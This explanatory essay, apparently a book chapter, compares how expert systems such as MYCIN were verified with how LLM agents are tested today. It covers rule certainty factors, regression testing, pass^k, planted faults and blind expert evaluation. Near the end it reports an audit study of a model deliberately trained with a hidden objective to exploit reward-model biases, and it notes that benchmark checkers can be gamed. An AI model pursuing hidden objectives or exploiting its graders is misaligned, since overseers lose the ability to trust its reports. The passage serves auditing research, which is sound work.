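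Testers could also vary the numbers in the rules. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter by MYCIN's developers, describes a 1979 experiment in which Clancey and Cooper rounded every rule's certainty factor to a coarser scale and reran ten meningitis cases. MYCIN's original scale had 1,000 steps between 0 and 1. With five intervals, for example, the only positive values left were 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.

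| Intervals between 0 and 1 | Cases (of 10) with a different list of organisms | Cases (of 10) with different drugs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 9 | 3 |

Even with two intervals, which left only the values 0, 0.5 and 1, MYCIN recommended the same drugs in seven of the ten cases. Its chains of reasoning were short, and a single rule often settled a conclusion, so small errors had little chance to build up. But one antibiotic also works against many organisms, so the drugs would often stay the same even when the diagnosis changed. The list of organisms is therefore a better measure of how sensitive the reasoning was. With three intervals, that list changed in half the cases.

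The developers had already disagreed about this in emails from 1976. Clancey wrote that changing a certainty factor by up to 0.2 made no difference as long as it stayed above 0.2, the threshold for a rule's conditions. Victor Yu, who was writing the meningitis rules, replied that this was certainly not true of his, because he used weights as small as 0.05 and expected them to add up. The 1979 experiment is some evidence against his objection. A weight of 0.05 becomes zero on the five-interval scale, yet none of the ten drug recommendations changed. But ten cases are too few to rule out others in which several small weights together would have changed the recommendation.

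*The Problem of Evaluation*, a later chapter on the same project, concludes that the exact numbers mattered less than the content and structure of the rules. It also recommends regression testing, which means keeping a library of old cases and rerunning all of them after each change. New rules can interact with old ones in unexpected ways. Suppose that in an old case MYCIN's belief in a fungal infection was 0.15, below the threshold for satisfying any other rule. A new rule contributes 0.1, and the combining formula gives 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.85 = 0.235. This is above the threshold, so rules that never fired in that case may now fire and change the treatment. The new rule may be reasonable, and reading it alone would not reveal this effect.

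Rushby describes a strict form of regression testing, which repeats every earlier test, and a less laborious one, which repeats a selection that usually includes every case that has ever failed. Running each case once was enough for MYCIN, because any difference in its advice had to come from the change to the system.

### What a tester can cover in an agent

Rule coverage has no settled counterpart in a neural network. Measuring how much of the network's code the tests run doesn't help, because almost any input runs nearly all of it. In *DeepXplore* (2017), Pei and colleagues proposed measuring neuron coverage instead. A neuron is one of the network's small computing units, and a set of tests covers it if at least one test pushes its output above a chosen threshold. Harel-Canada and colleagues tested this measure in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*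 (2020). When they generated test sets with higher neuron coverage for networks that processed images, the sets exposed fewer defects, their inputs were less natural, and they were more biased towards particular outputs.

That study did not cover language models, but there is a general reason to doubt the analogy. An expert could read a MYCIN rule and decide whether it should have fired in a given case, but people usually cannot make that judgement about a single unit in a language model. Knowing that a test activated a unit therefore reveals little about what the test checked.

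Structural testing is still possible for the scaffold. Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026), in *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*, describe a method from BMW and Amazon Web Services in which the scaffold records a trace of every step, such as a model call or tool use. During the test, a stand-in that returns a prepared reply replaces the model. Automatic checks then compare the trace with the expected behaviour. For instance, a developer could prepare a reply that requests a payment and check that the scaffold obtains approval before calling the payment tool.

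Such a test is fast and gives the same result each time, so developers can run it after every change to the code. It shows whether the scaffold handles a particular reply correctly, but not how often the real model would give that reply.

Scaffold tests should also include tasks that the agent cannot finish, because agents can get stuck in a loop, as the backpack program did. In *VReAct*, Afoud and Wu (2026) gave a small language model questions that each required four linked facts. Without outside checks, the agent answered none in ten attempts and kept going until it reached a limit on steps or text. With outside checks and no separate planning stage, it answered eight times out of ten and declined to answer the other two. Simple program logic made eight of the nine corrections across the study. The pilot had only 47 runs on five questions, and its design could not separate the effect of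 the checks from that of other controls on the loop.

For the model itself, only coverage of situations remains. Functional testing carries over well here. A tester can sort requests into classes, as Rushby and Crow did, and include empty requests, conflicting requests and requests that break an assumption in the documentation.

### Running the same case several times

An agent that succeeds once on a task may fail on the next attempt. Testers therefore measure the probability that it succeeds in all of k runs, often written pass^k. If an agent succeeds 90 percent of the time and the runs are independent, the probability of eight successes in a row is

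0.9^8 = 0.43

An agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time might be useful when a person reviews its work. But if a business leaves it to handle eight requests of the same kind unattended, it is more likely than not to fail at least once.

The calculation assumes that the agent has the same 90 percent chance of succeeding on every task. Another agent might always succeed on nine tasks out of ten and always fail on the tenth. Both agents average 90 percent, so an average from single runs cannot distinguish them. But the second agent's chance of eight successes in a row on a randomly chosen task is 90 percent, not 43. It is also much easier to manage, because its users can learn which tasks not to give it.

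Estimating pass^k takes many runs. *AgentWorld* (2026), a framework for testing agents, uses a standard formula for an agent that succeeds c times in n trials:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of n. If eight of ten trials succeed, only one of the 45 possible sets of eight trials consists entirely of successes, so the estimate for k = 8 is 1/45, or 2.2 percent. *AgentWorld* presents this as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. But if the agent's true success rate were 80 percent and the runs were independent, the chance would be 0.8^8, or 17 percent. The formula is correct on average over many repetitions, but with ten trials the estimate is very unstable. One more success would raise it from 2.2 to 20 percent, and two more would raise it to 100 percent. Estimating the chance of eight successes in a row reliably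 takes far more than ten trials.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report the broadest recent measurements of agent consistency in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark. Each agent attempted each task five times. An agent with success rate p on a task received a consistency score of (2p − 1)², so five successes or five failures score 1, four successes score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Because an agent that always fails scores the same as one that always succeeds, the score measures consistency separately from ability.

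Consistency was low for all the models. An overall reliability score, which also covered changes in conditions and the accuracy of the agents' stated confidence, improved only slightly over the two years, although the models had become much more capable. The gain was moderate in customer service and close to zero on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action across runs but in a different order. The newest models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, already have more capable successors, so the scores may be out of date.

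The study also shows that switching off the random choice of words isn't enough to make an agent repeatable. Rabanser and colleagues did this for every model that allowed it, and results still varied. Adding the same numbers in a different order can change the rounding slightly, and the order can depend on how busy the server is. A small rounding difference can change a word, and the agent's later steps build on that word.

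### Rewording a task and changing the model

Sensitivity analysis is in one way easier for agents than it was for expert systems. When testers of a medical expert system slightly changed a patient's symptoms, they needed an expert to decide whether the diagnosis should change too. Rewording a request to an agent doesn't change the correct outcome, and a program can often check for that outcome.

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) used this approach on 20 tasks such as booking meetings and flights. The test program ignored the agent's wording and checked the final state of the system, such as whether the right passenger had a confirmed reservation. With the original instructions, agents built on Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 96.9 percent of 160 runs. The rate fell to 88.1 percent when the instructions had different wording, irrelevant details and corrections partway through. On travel tasks,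 one type of agent succeeded in 87.5 percent of single runs, but succeeded twice in a row only 75 percent of the time. The models are old and there were only five tasks of each kind, so the figures illustrate the method better than they indicate how current agents perform.

Rabanser and colleagues tried five rewordings of each task and found that the effect varied widely between models, with modest improvement in the latest ones. Most agents coped well when the researchers made tools fail at random. Surprisingly, harmless rewording could cause more trouble than tool failures, but the simulated failures covered only some of those that agents meet in practice. Another language model wrote the rewordings, and any that accidentally changed the task would have made the agents look more fragile than they were.

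Testers also have to separate the effect of a new wording from ordinary variation between runs. Suppose an agent has a 90 percent chance of success on a task however the request is phrased. If a tester runs each of two wordings once, the results will differ 18 percent of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), and the tester might blame the wording when it had no effect. The tester has to run both versions repeatedly to find out whether the success rate has changed.

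Regression testing has the same problem. If an agent has a 90 percent chance of passing each of 100 old cases, and a developer runs them twice without changing anything, about nine cases that passed the first time will fail the second time, and about nine that failed will pass. Under the old method, which treated any newly failing case as a sign of a fault in the latest change, the developer would look for nine faults that do not exist. Agent developers need to compare success rates over several runs of each case, which multiplies the cost of testing.

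They also have to rerun the library whenever a supplier updates the model. Updates are riskier when a developer has adjusted a prompt until the tests pass, because the prompt may rely on behavior specific to one model, much as the backpack program relied on the way CLIPS broke ties. The supplier has not promised to preserve that behavior, and a more capable model may lack it. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating tests over time even when the agent stays the same, because the websites, databases and tools it uses change.

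*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting the minimum acceptable results before the runs begin, which applies Rushby's idea of minimum competency to repeated tests. It also recommends adding runs where results vary or mistakes would be costly, and reporting each measure separately so that a good consistency score cannot offset a prohibited payment. Rabanser and colleagues kept safety out of their overall score for a similar reason. An agent that behaves safely 99 percent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1 percent would have an excellent average. Five runs of a task would usually miss the catastrophe, and showing that a failure occurs less than 1 percent of the time would take far more runs than any of these studies used.

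## Experiments that tested the checking methods themselves

When a check finds no faults in a system, either the system has none or the check missed them. To judge which is more likely, a developer has to know how often the check finds faults that are present. Researchers can measure this by planting faults in a working system and calculating the share that the check detects. Software engineers score sets of tests this way. They call the method mutation testing, and had studied it for more than three decades when Jia and Harman surveyed the field.

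*Evaluating Verification and Validation Methods in Knowledge Engineering* (Preece, 2001) reviewed five studies of how well checking methods worked on expert systems. Preece was surprised that there were so few. Three of the studies tested the methods on faults that researchers had planted, and the other two on faults that the developers had made by accident.

### A small system with planted faults

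At the University of Minnesota, Kirani, Zualkernan and Tsai, in *Comparative evaluation of expert system testing methods*, used a 41-rule program that diagnosed problems in chip manufacturing. They introduced some faults into its specification, some into its design and some into the finished program. They then tried functional testing, structural testing and a simple checker that compared rules in pairs. Preece gives the share of faults that each method found:

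| Method | Specification faults | Design faults | Implementation faults |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule checker | 38% | 27% | 19% |
| Structural testing | 54% | 68% | 74% |
| Functional testing | 75% | 92% | 62% |

Functional testing did best on specification and design faults, but structural testing found more of the implementation faults. A single average for each method would have hidden this difference.

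The rule checker came last at every stage, but Preece doubted that one could infer much from this about better checkers. The program was so small that testers could try every possible input, which is rarely possible in industry, and the checker could detect only conflicts and redundancies between two rules. The study also had no data on the overlap between the faults each method found. This overlap matters because a checker that finds only 19 percent of faults may still be worth running if the tests miss most of those.

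Detection rates this different change what a clean result is worth. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a rule base contains a particular implementation fault. The rule checker, which would find such a fault 19 percent of the time, reports nothing. The chance that the fault is there is now

(0.5 × 0.81) / (0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5) = 0.45

so the developer has learned very little. If structural testing, with its 74 percent detection rate, had found nothing, the chance would have fallen to 21 percent.

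### Faults the developers had left behind

Rushby and Crow's study of NASA's backpack program used no planted faults, so nobody knew how many faults there were to find. Preece concluded that the study gave no reliable evidence about the methods.

Preece and Shinghal, in *Foundation and Application of Knowledge Base Verification*, had the same difficulty but examined more systems. Working at Concordia University in Montreal, they ran Preece's rule checker, COVER, on completed programs. Preece's review lists the results for four:

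| Program | Size (rules and other objects) | Redundancies | Conflicts | Loops | Gaps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NASA backpack faults | 170 | 10 | – | – | – |
| Choice of adhesive tape | 230 | 5 | 4 | – | 16 |
| UK health care planning | 405 | 5 | 40 | 4 | 17 |
| Bell Canada fault diagnosis | 1,060 | 7 | 10 | – | – |

The original paper covers a fifth program, for neurological diagnosis, that is not in the review. It describes that program and NASA's as demonstrations, whereas the review calls all four of its programs real applications. The review's counts also seem to leave out some harmless anomalies. For example, the review lists no gaps for the Bell Canada program, but Preece and Shinghal describe one that COVER reported there. No rule covered a user who replaced a fuse that had not blown, and the program never needed such a rule.

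Other findings were real errors. One of the backpack program's rules could never fire because it required an impossible combination, with the automatic attitude hold off while the gyroscope was on. The rule should have required the attitude hold to be on. In the health care program, one rule concluded that a homeless patient would not be going home, while another marked the question of going home as irrelevant.

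The developers had already tested these programs on many cases and delivered them to users, so COVER found errors that ordinary testing had missed. This is good evidence that a rule checker can add something, but it doesn't establish a detection rate, because an error that both the tests and COVER missed would not be counted. Preece and Shinghal thought the most useful checks were those that took the least computation, which looked for conditions that nothing could satisfy and conclusions that nothing used. Those anomalies were usually errors, while overlapping rules, loops and gaps were more often intentional.

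### Inspectors with and without a tool

The contractor SAIC studied how people search for faults in expert systems, in work for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the electricity industry's research institute. SAIC's *Guidelines for the verification and validation of expert system software* describes a three-day experiment with 20 participants, most of them from nuclear utilities, a regulator's training centre and other outside organisations. Ten worked on a program that tracked emergency procedures for one type of reactor, and the other ten on one that assessed safety at another type. Within each group, half searched for faults by hand and half also had the output of a checking tool. SAIC knew of no earlier behavioural experiment on any verification or validation method.

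According to Preece, the groups with a tool found almost twice as many faults in 18 percent less time, and raised half as many false alarms. Those using VERITE, an enhanced version of COVER, found 59 percent of the planted faults, and those using MetaCheck found 69 percent. These figures imply that people working by hand found about a third of them. Preece considered inspection by hand the least reliable of the common methods, although developers used it most.

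MetaCheck did not exist as a working program, so the researchers simulated its output using extra engineering information about the two systems. The 69 percent is therefore an estimate of what such a tool might achieve. With five people in each group, a few unusually good inspectors could also have shifted the results. Because nobody ran the systems on test cases, the experiment cannot show whether a developer with limited time should buy a checker or write more tests.

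### Three tools on a satellite program

The Savoie study, *Evaluation of Verification Tools for Knowledge-Based Systems* by Preece, Talbot and Vignollet, came closest to answering that question. It used GIBUS, a 207-rule program built for the European Space Agency to monitor satellite batteries. Excessive discharge shortens a battery's life and in extreme cases can destroy the satellite. The program had already been validated, so the researchers treated it as correct. People with experience of debugging such systems then made three faulty copies, planting about 25 faults in each without considering whether the tools could detect them.

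The researchers ran three tools on each copy. SACCO looked for inconsistent and redundant rules, a completeness checker looked for missing knowledge, and SYCOJET generated test cases. The researchers used the original program's results as the reference standard. When a faulty copy gave a different result on a test case, they searched for the cause.

Together the tools found 55 of the 77 faults, or 71 percent, and at least 61 percent in every copy. SACCO found 30, the completeness checker 26 and the test cases 25. The results depended heavily on the type of fault:

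| Type of planted fault | Planted | Found by at least one tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong object | 13 | 13 |
| Wrong attribute | 12 | 10 |
| Wrong value (in words) | 14 | 13 |
| Wrong number | 10 | 1 |
| Wrong, missing or extra condition | 13 | 8 |
| Missing conclusion | 2 | 1 |
| Deleted rule | 6 | 5 |
| Typing or editing slip | 7 | 4 |

The original paper reports that eight of the detected faults in each of the three copies were found by more than one tool, which makes 24 of the 55, or 44 percent. Preece's later review puts the share at less than 29 percent, but the totals for the separate tools support the higher figure. They add up to 81 detections of 55 faults, so 26 were repeats, as would happen if 22 faults were found twice and two were found three times.

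The tools therefore overlapped more than the review suggests, but they still complemented each other. Of the other 31 faults, the completeness checker alone found 13, the test cases alone found 10 and SACCO alone found 8.

The checkers took less time than testing. For each copy, a person needed about two hours to analyse SACCO's results, four hours for the completeness checker's and two days for the test results. Generating the test cases took another two days of computing on a workstation that was slow even then. These figures exclude the time experts would normally spend explaining which facts are incompatible and giving the right answer to each test, because the researchers took most of that information from the original program.

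The test cases covered at most 46 percent of the rules, so more testing might have found more faults. Higher coverage usually revealed more faults, but in one copy, 38 cases covering 46 percent of the rules revealed fewer than 29 cases covering 37.5 percent. Preece and colleagues could not explain this result.

### How planted faults mislead

A detection rate for planted faults applies to natural ones only if the two are alike. In the Savoie study, about one planted fault in eight was a wrong number. The tools found one of those ten, and 54 of the other 67. If half the faults in a real program were wrong numbers, and the tools did as well on each kind as they had before, they would find

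(0.5 × 0.10) + (0.5 × 0.81) = 0.45

or 45 percent of all faults instead of 71. The tools would be no worse. The headline figure depends partly on the mixture of faults that the experimenters chose, and nobody knew what mixture to expect in practice. Preece and colleagues based their list on faults seen in earlier systems, which helps, but they did not measure how common each kind was.

Planted faults can also be easier to find because experimenters make them by damaging a working program. When an experimenter deletes a rule, other rules still refer to the facts it supplied, and a completeness checker can detect that those facts are missing. When the designers never thought of a situation, the rules may contain no such sign of the omission. The backpack program failed to handle several commands at once and relied on the order of its rules. Both faults were of this kind, and neither resembles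 a small edit to a correct program.

How experimenters recognise a failure also affects the results. Because the Savoie researchers could compare every output with the original program's, they noticed numerical differences that an expert might have overlooked. But they had no expert to choose realistic test cases or help trace a failure to its cause, so testing may have looked better or worse than it would in practice.

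The researchers' ties to the tools are also some reason for concern. Preece had written COVER and worked on both the Concordia and Savoie studies, and Vignollet had co-written the paper describing SACCO and SYCOJET. Other people planted the faults, which was a sensible protection, but a test by researchers with no stake in the tools would have been more convincing.

### The larger study that Preece wanted

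Preece concluded that the evidence was sparse and almost impossible to combine. The studies used different systems, different checkers and slightly different kinds of fault. None provided data on formal proofs, and all applied the methods to finished programs rather than to their designs. However, he saw some evidence that the methods complemented each other, and he thought no study had shown any of them to be too weak to use.

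He proposed a much larger experiment. Researchers would first collect examples of every main type of expert system, including the design documents from each stage of development. They would define each checking method precisely enough for different teams to apply it the same way. They would then list faults based on errors observed in actual projects and plant them in many copies of each system. Finally, they would run every method on every copy until they had enough results for statistical confidence.

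Preece expected compiling a list of realistic faults to be one of the hardest parts, partly because engineers did not like to publicize their failures. New kinds of systems also kept appearing, so any collection of examples would go out of date. Both problems are at least as serious for language model agents, whose underlying models change every few months.

### Testing the tests for agents

Agent developers also depend on checks that can be wrong, such as the programs that decide whether an agent has completed a benchmark task. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) audited several of these programs in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. On the airline tasks in τ-bench, an agent that did nothing scored 38 percent, because the benchmark counted an empty response as a success on some tasks. They also found that SWE-bench Verified, in which agents repair real software,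 had too few tests to catch some incorrect repairs.

An agent that does nothing can serve as a simple planted fault, since the auditors know in advance that it has no ability. If it scores well, the scoring needs checking. This kind of audit can prove that a scoring program makes mistakes but, like the Concordia study, it can't show how many mistakes went undetected.

When a program cannot score the output, developers often use another language model as a judge. Its error rates distort the comparison between agents. Suppose a judge passes 90 percent of correct outputs and 30 percent of incorrect ones. An agent that is right 70 percent of the time will appear to succeed in

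(0.7 × 0.9) + (0.3 × 0.3) = 0.72

or 72 percent of cases, which looks accurate. But an agent that is right only 40 percent of the time will appear to succeed in 54 percent, so a real gap of 30 points shrinks to 18. A developer who has measured both error rates can work backwards to the true figures, provided the judge makes mistakes at the same rate for both agents. It may not, if one of them writes more persuasively.

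Two judges can agree because they share a mistake, so measuring their agreement doesn't replace testing them on outputs already known to be right or wrong.

*Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification* (Zhang, Seedat and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of checking an agent's medical diagnoses. The agent worked through hospital cases step by step, examining the patient's history and ordering tests before it named a disease. The researchers took 5,000 partial runs whose final diagnoses they knew to be right or wrong, and had a language model rate each step. When the model relied only on its own knowledge, its ratings did not differ significantly between the right and wrong runs. The ratings clearly differed when the model also had the clinical guideline for the diagnosis the agent had reached.

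The ratings still weren't probabilities, so Zhang and colleagues converted them using runs with known outcomes. Their full method used several guidelines and added extra checks when the result was uncertain. Given one correct and one incorrect diagnosis, it gave higher confidence to the correct one more than 94 percent of the time.

These were the agent's own mistakes, which avoids the main weakness of planted faults. However, each partial run took its label from the final diagnosis, so a sensible first step counted as wrong if the agent made a mistake later. That makes the unaided judge look somewhat worse than it was, although the judge with guidelines was scored against the same labels. The study covered only three diseases, and a judge that works well on those could do badly on others or with an agent that makes different mistakes.

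The nearest modern equivalent of planting a fault in a rule base is training one into a model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its hidden objective. Three found the objective, using methods that included searching the training data and analyzing the model's internal activity. The fourth team, which could only send the model requests and read its replies, did not find it.

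The exercise shows that auditors can sometimes find a flaw of this kind, and suggests that access to the weights and training data helps. It is weak evidence of how often they would succeed, because three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true detection rate anywhere between about 20 and 99 percent, and the four teams did not have equal access. The teams also had no unflawed model to examine, so the exercise could not measure a false alarm rate. A flaw that researchers train in on purpose may leave clearer traces in the training data than one that arises by accident, much as a rule deleted from an expert system leaves broken links to other rules and a rule that was never written does not.

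## Blind comparison with human experts

Most of the checks described so far need someone who can tell a right answer from a wrong one. In fields such as medicine, that is usually an expert, and experts may distrust computers or disagree with one another. MYCIN's developers ran into both problems. They ran three evaluations during the 1970s and designed each new one to fix faults in the one before.

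### Judges who knew they were rating a computer

By 1973 the Stanford group had run MYCIN on about a hundred cases of bacteraemia, an infection of the blood. Physicians on the project were impressed, but the group did not want to rely on their praise. As *The Problem of Evaluation* recounts, Shortliffe asked five infectious disease specialists at Stanford to review the program's advice on 15 cases. Each specialist ran the first case himself and read printouts of the other 14.

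The group chose expert opinion as the reference standard because the patients' outcomes were a poor one. If MYCIN recommended drugs that covered the four most likely bacteria, and the laboratory later grew a rare fifth that no specialist expected, few physicians would call the advice wrong. Patients also sometimes die despite the best available treatment or recover despite a bad one.

The specialists approved of just under 75 percent of the advice. That seemed low for an expert program, but nobody knew what score a human expert would get. The specialists complained that they could not get a feel for a patient from a printout, and they seemed to judge the program more strictly than they would a colleague. They also worked where the program's developers worked, so critics doubted that physicians elsewhere would approve.

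The second study also used 15 bacteraemia cases. The group recruited five judges from Stanford and five from other centres, paid them a little, and sent them copies of the patients' charts instead of printouts. Some took more than a year to reply. Approval was again about 75 percent, although the developers had improved the rules between the studies. The judges still knew they were rating a computer, and one objected that it lacked "an adequate sense of how sick this patient is".

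The developers wanted a majority of experts to approve MYCIN's advice in at least 90 percent of cases before anyone used it on patients. After it reached 75 percent in two studies, they began to wonder whether experts disagreed too much for anyone to reach 90 percent.

### The meningitis study

The third study was blind and scored people alongside the program. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) reports that a physician who did not know MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult cases of meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain, from a county hospital's records. The ten had to include tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial cases, with no more than three viral.

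The researchers collected ten treatment plans for each case. Nine came from MYCIN, five members of Stanford's infectious disease faculty, and a research fellow, a resident and a medical student, also from Stanford. MYCIN and the eight people worked from the same written summaries. The tenth plan was the treatment the hospital's physicians had actually given, which the researchers took from the records.

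The eight judges came from other institutions and had all published on treating meningitis. They received the prescriptions in random order and a standard format, and did not know that one prescriber was a program. Each judge wrote down his own treatment for a case, then marked each of the ten prescriptions as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative or not acceptable. The first two marks counted as approval.

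| Prescriber | Approving ratings (of 80) | Cases that most judges approved (of 10) | Cases where treatment missed a treatable infection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Hospital's physicians | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
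| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN ranked first, and no human prescriber scored near 90 percent, so the 75 percent in the earlier results no longer looked like a failure. The student's score was also useful, because if the student had done as well as the faculty, MYCIN's high score might only have shown that the judges could not recognise bad prescribing.

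The last column shows whether the prescriptions covered the infection, which the ratings don't capture. A judge could mark a prescription unacceptable because it included an unnecessary drug or because it left tuberculosis untreated, and both marks counted the same. MYCIN covered the infection in all ten cases, and the judges' objections were less serious. In the three cases where it did not win a majority, it had prescribed penicillin alone, and many judges preferred a different drug or a combination. The hospital's physicians also covered the infection in every case, but they prescribed two or three drugs in eight cases, and in six of those one drug or none would have been enough.

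The study could not show whether knowing that the advice came from a computer had made the earlier judges harsher. Under blind conditions, 70 percent of cases were approved by most judges, slightly less than before, but the disease and the cases were also different. Measuring the bias would have required showing similar judges the same advice with and without its source. Blinding was still the right choice because it removed any such bias.

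### How often the judges agreed

Reed Letsinger, a graduate student in the group, reanalysed the ratings in 1979, and *The Problem of Evaluation* reports what he found. Any two judges agreed on whether a treatment was acceptable only 59.1 percent of the time. The judges approved 428 of the 800 prescriptions they rated, or 53.5 percent, so judges who approved that share at random would have agreed in

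0.535² + 0.465² = 0.50

or 50 percent of cases. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was about 0.18.

Letsinger also found that 53 of the 100 prescriptions had no clear verdict, meaning that fewer than six of the eight judges took the same side.

Such disagreement pushes all the scores towards the middle. If the judges had agreed no more often than expected by chance, every prescriber would have scored about 53.5 percent, however good or bad its prescriptions were. The small gaps between the better prescribers are therefore hard to interpret.

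Of the 800 ratings, 37 (4.6 percent) were plainly inconsistent. In 15 cases, a judge rejected a treatment identical to his own, and in another 22, a judge gave different marks to the same treatment from different prescribers. The likely cause was the form, which asked the judges to consider only the choice of drugs but also showed the doses. Some judges apparently marked prescriptions down for the dose.

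Letsinger looked for a pattern that would explain the rest of the disagreement. The disagreement was spread fairly evenly across cases and prescribers, so the group could not have removed it by dropping a few confusing cases. Some judges were more lenient than others, but judges of similar leniency agreed with each other no more often than other pairs did. There were faint signs of two schools of thought, but these could not explain much.

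He then scored the judges themselves. In 71 of 80 instances, a judge's own treatment matched one of the prescriptions, so the other judges had in effect already rated it. The judges averaged 69.9 percent by those ratings, and half of them scored higher than every prescriber, including MYCIN.

The judges may have been better physicians, but they also had an advantage. The form asked for their own treatment on the first page and listed the ten prescriptions on the next, so they could look ahead. The list may have reminded them of possibilities they would have missed. Leaving out the nine unmatched treatments may also have helped them, since an unusual treatment is more likely to draw objections. MYCIN's first place therefore depended on the people it was compared with.

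### What ten cases can establish

Yu and colleagues used an analysis of variance to test whether the ten prescribers were equally good. The test compares the variation between prescribers with the variation within each prescriber's scores. They reported F = 3.29 with 9 and 70 degrees of freedom. A value this large would occur less than 1 percent of the time if the prescribers were equally good.

The degrees of freedom reveal what the researchers counted as a score. The first number is the number of prescribers minus one. The second is the number of scores minus the number of prescribers, so there must have been 80 scores:

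10 prescribers × 8 judges = 80 scores, and 80 − 10 = 70

Each score was one judge's total for one prescriber over all ten cases. If the researchers had used a total for each case instead, there would have been 100 scores and 90 degrees of freedom. Because they added up the cases before the test, it didn't account for variation between cases. The result is evidence that a different panel would also find differences between these prescribers on these ten patients, but not that the differences would hold for other patients.

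That gap matters because there were only ten cases. Even if they had been a random sample, approval by most judges in seven of ten would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 35 and 93 percent. Yu and colleagues instead selected varied and difficult patients, because they feared that consecutive admissions would be too alike to test the program fully. That is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it does not estimate how often the advice would be acceptable on an ordinary ward. The researchers named the small number of cases as their main limitation and attributed it to the time the judges needed. They added that MYCIN had done well in less formal tests on several hundred other cases.

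A significant F value also doesn't show which prescribers differed. For that, the researchers used Tukey's test, which sets a minimum gap between any two. The published figures imply that the variance between judges' totals for one prescriber was about 2.91. With ten prescribers, the test's multiplier is about 4.63, so the minimum gap is

4.63 × √(2.91 / 8) = 2.8 cases out of 10

or 28 percentage points. MYCIN was 35 points ahead of the student, which passes. It was 20 points ahead of the resident and 22.5 ahead of the lowest-scoring faculty member, and neither gap is large enough. The study therefore established that MYCIN prescribed better than one medical student, for these patients.

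Yu and colleagues concluded that MYCIN compared favourably with the faculty, which fairly describes the scores. But a program that scored 40 percent would not have differed significantly from the best faculty member either. To show that a system is as good as an expert, researchers have to decide in advance how much worse it can score and still count as equally good, then collect enough cases to rule out a larger gap.

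### Weighting the judges

*Towards Validation of Rule-Based Systems* (Knauf, Philippow and colleagues, 2000) proposed a method based on the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a person by their answers. In the proposed method, a panel of experts and the system solve the same cases. The organisers mix the answers and remove the names, and each expert rates every answer, including their own. If some experts are more reliable judges than others, their ratings could count for more.

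The organisers then estimate each expert's competence on each case. An expert loses credit for answering "I don't know", for giving his own anonymous answer a bad mark, or for an answer that the other experts rate poorly. Each expert also states how certain he is of each rating. The system's score on a case is a weighted average, where k is an expert's competence, c his certainty and r his rating, all between 0 and 1:

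score = Σ(k × c × r) / Σ(k × c)

Suppose two experts approve an answer and a third rejects it. Their competence is 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, and their certainty is 1, 0.5 and 1. The score is (0.9 + 0.25) / (0.9 + 0.25 + 0.4) = 0.74, compared with 0.67 if the three experts' votes counted equally.

The method uses inconsistencies like those in the meningitis ratings by giving an expert who rejects his own answer less influence on that case. The organisers also average the scores of all the cases in which a given rule produced the final answer, and rewrite the rule if the experts preferred a different answer in those cases.

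The method's weakness is that an expert's competence rating depends partly on what colleagues think. If only one expert knew about a new treatment, his judgement would count for less in the very case where he was right. Knauf and colleagues assumed that the panel collectively knew everything, although no individual did. That is a large assumption when experts disagree as much as MYCIN's judges did, and the paper reports no trial of the method that might support it.

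### A simple baseline

Expert systems can usefully be compared with linear models as well as with human experts. A linear model multiplies a few measurements by fixed weights and adds up the results. Rushby recommended this comparison, taking the idea from the psychologists Dawes and Corrigan, who reported an experiment on predicting students' grades at the University of Oregon. The figures below are correlations between predicted and actual grades, where 1 would be perfect.

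| Source of the prediction | Correlation with actual grades |
| --- | --- |
| Expert judges | 0.37 |
| Linear models fitted to the judges' own predictions | 0.43 |
| Linear models with random weights | 0.51 |
| Linear model with equal weights | 0.60 |
| Linear model fitted to the actual grades | 0.69 |

Adding up the measurements with equal weights beat the experts easily. Linear models like this work well when each measurement has a consistently positive or consistently negative relationship with the outcome, and when both the measurements and the outcome are noisy. In such a field, a program could match the experts and still do worse than a simple sum. Rushby concluded that an expert system had no advantage unless it clearly beat a linear model.

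He also suggested a way to save the experts' time. The tester runs many cases through both the system and the linear model, accepts most of those where the two agree, and sends the experts those where the two differ.

The meningitis study had no such baseline, so nobody knows how a simple score based on the patient's age and a few laboratory values would have performed. A linear model may not suit meningitis, because the meaning of one finding can depend on another.

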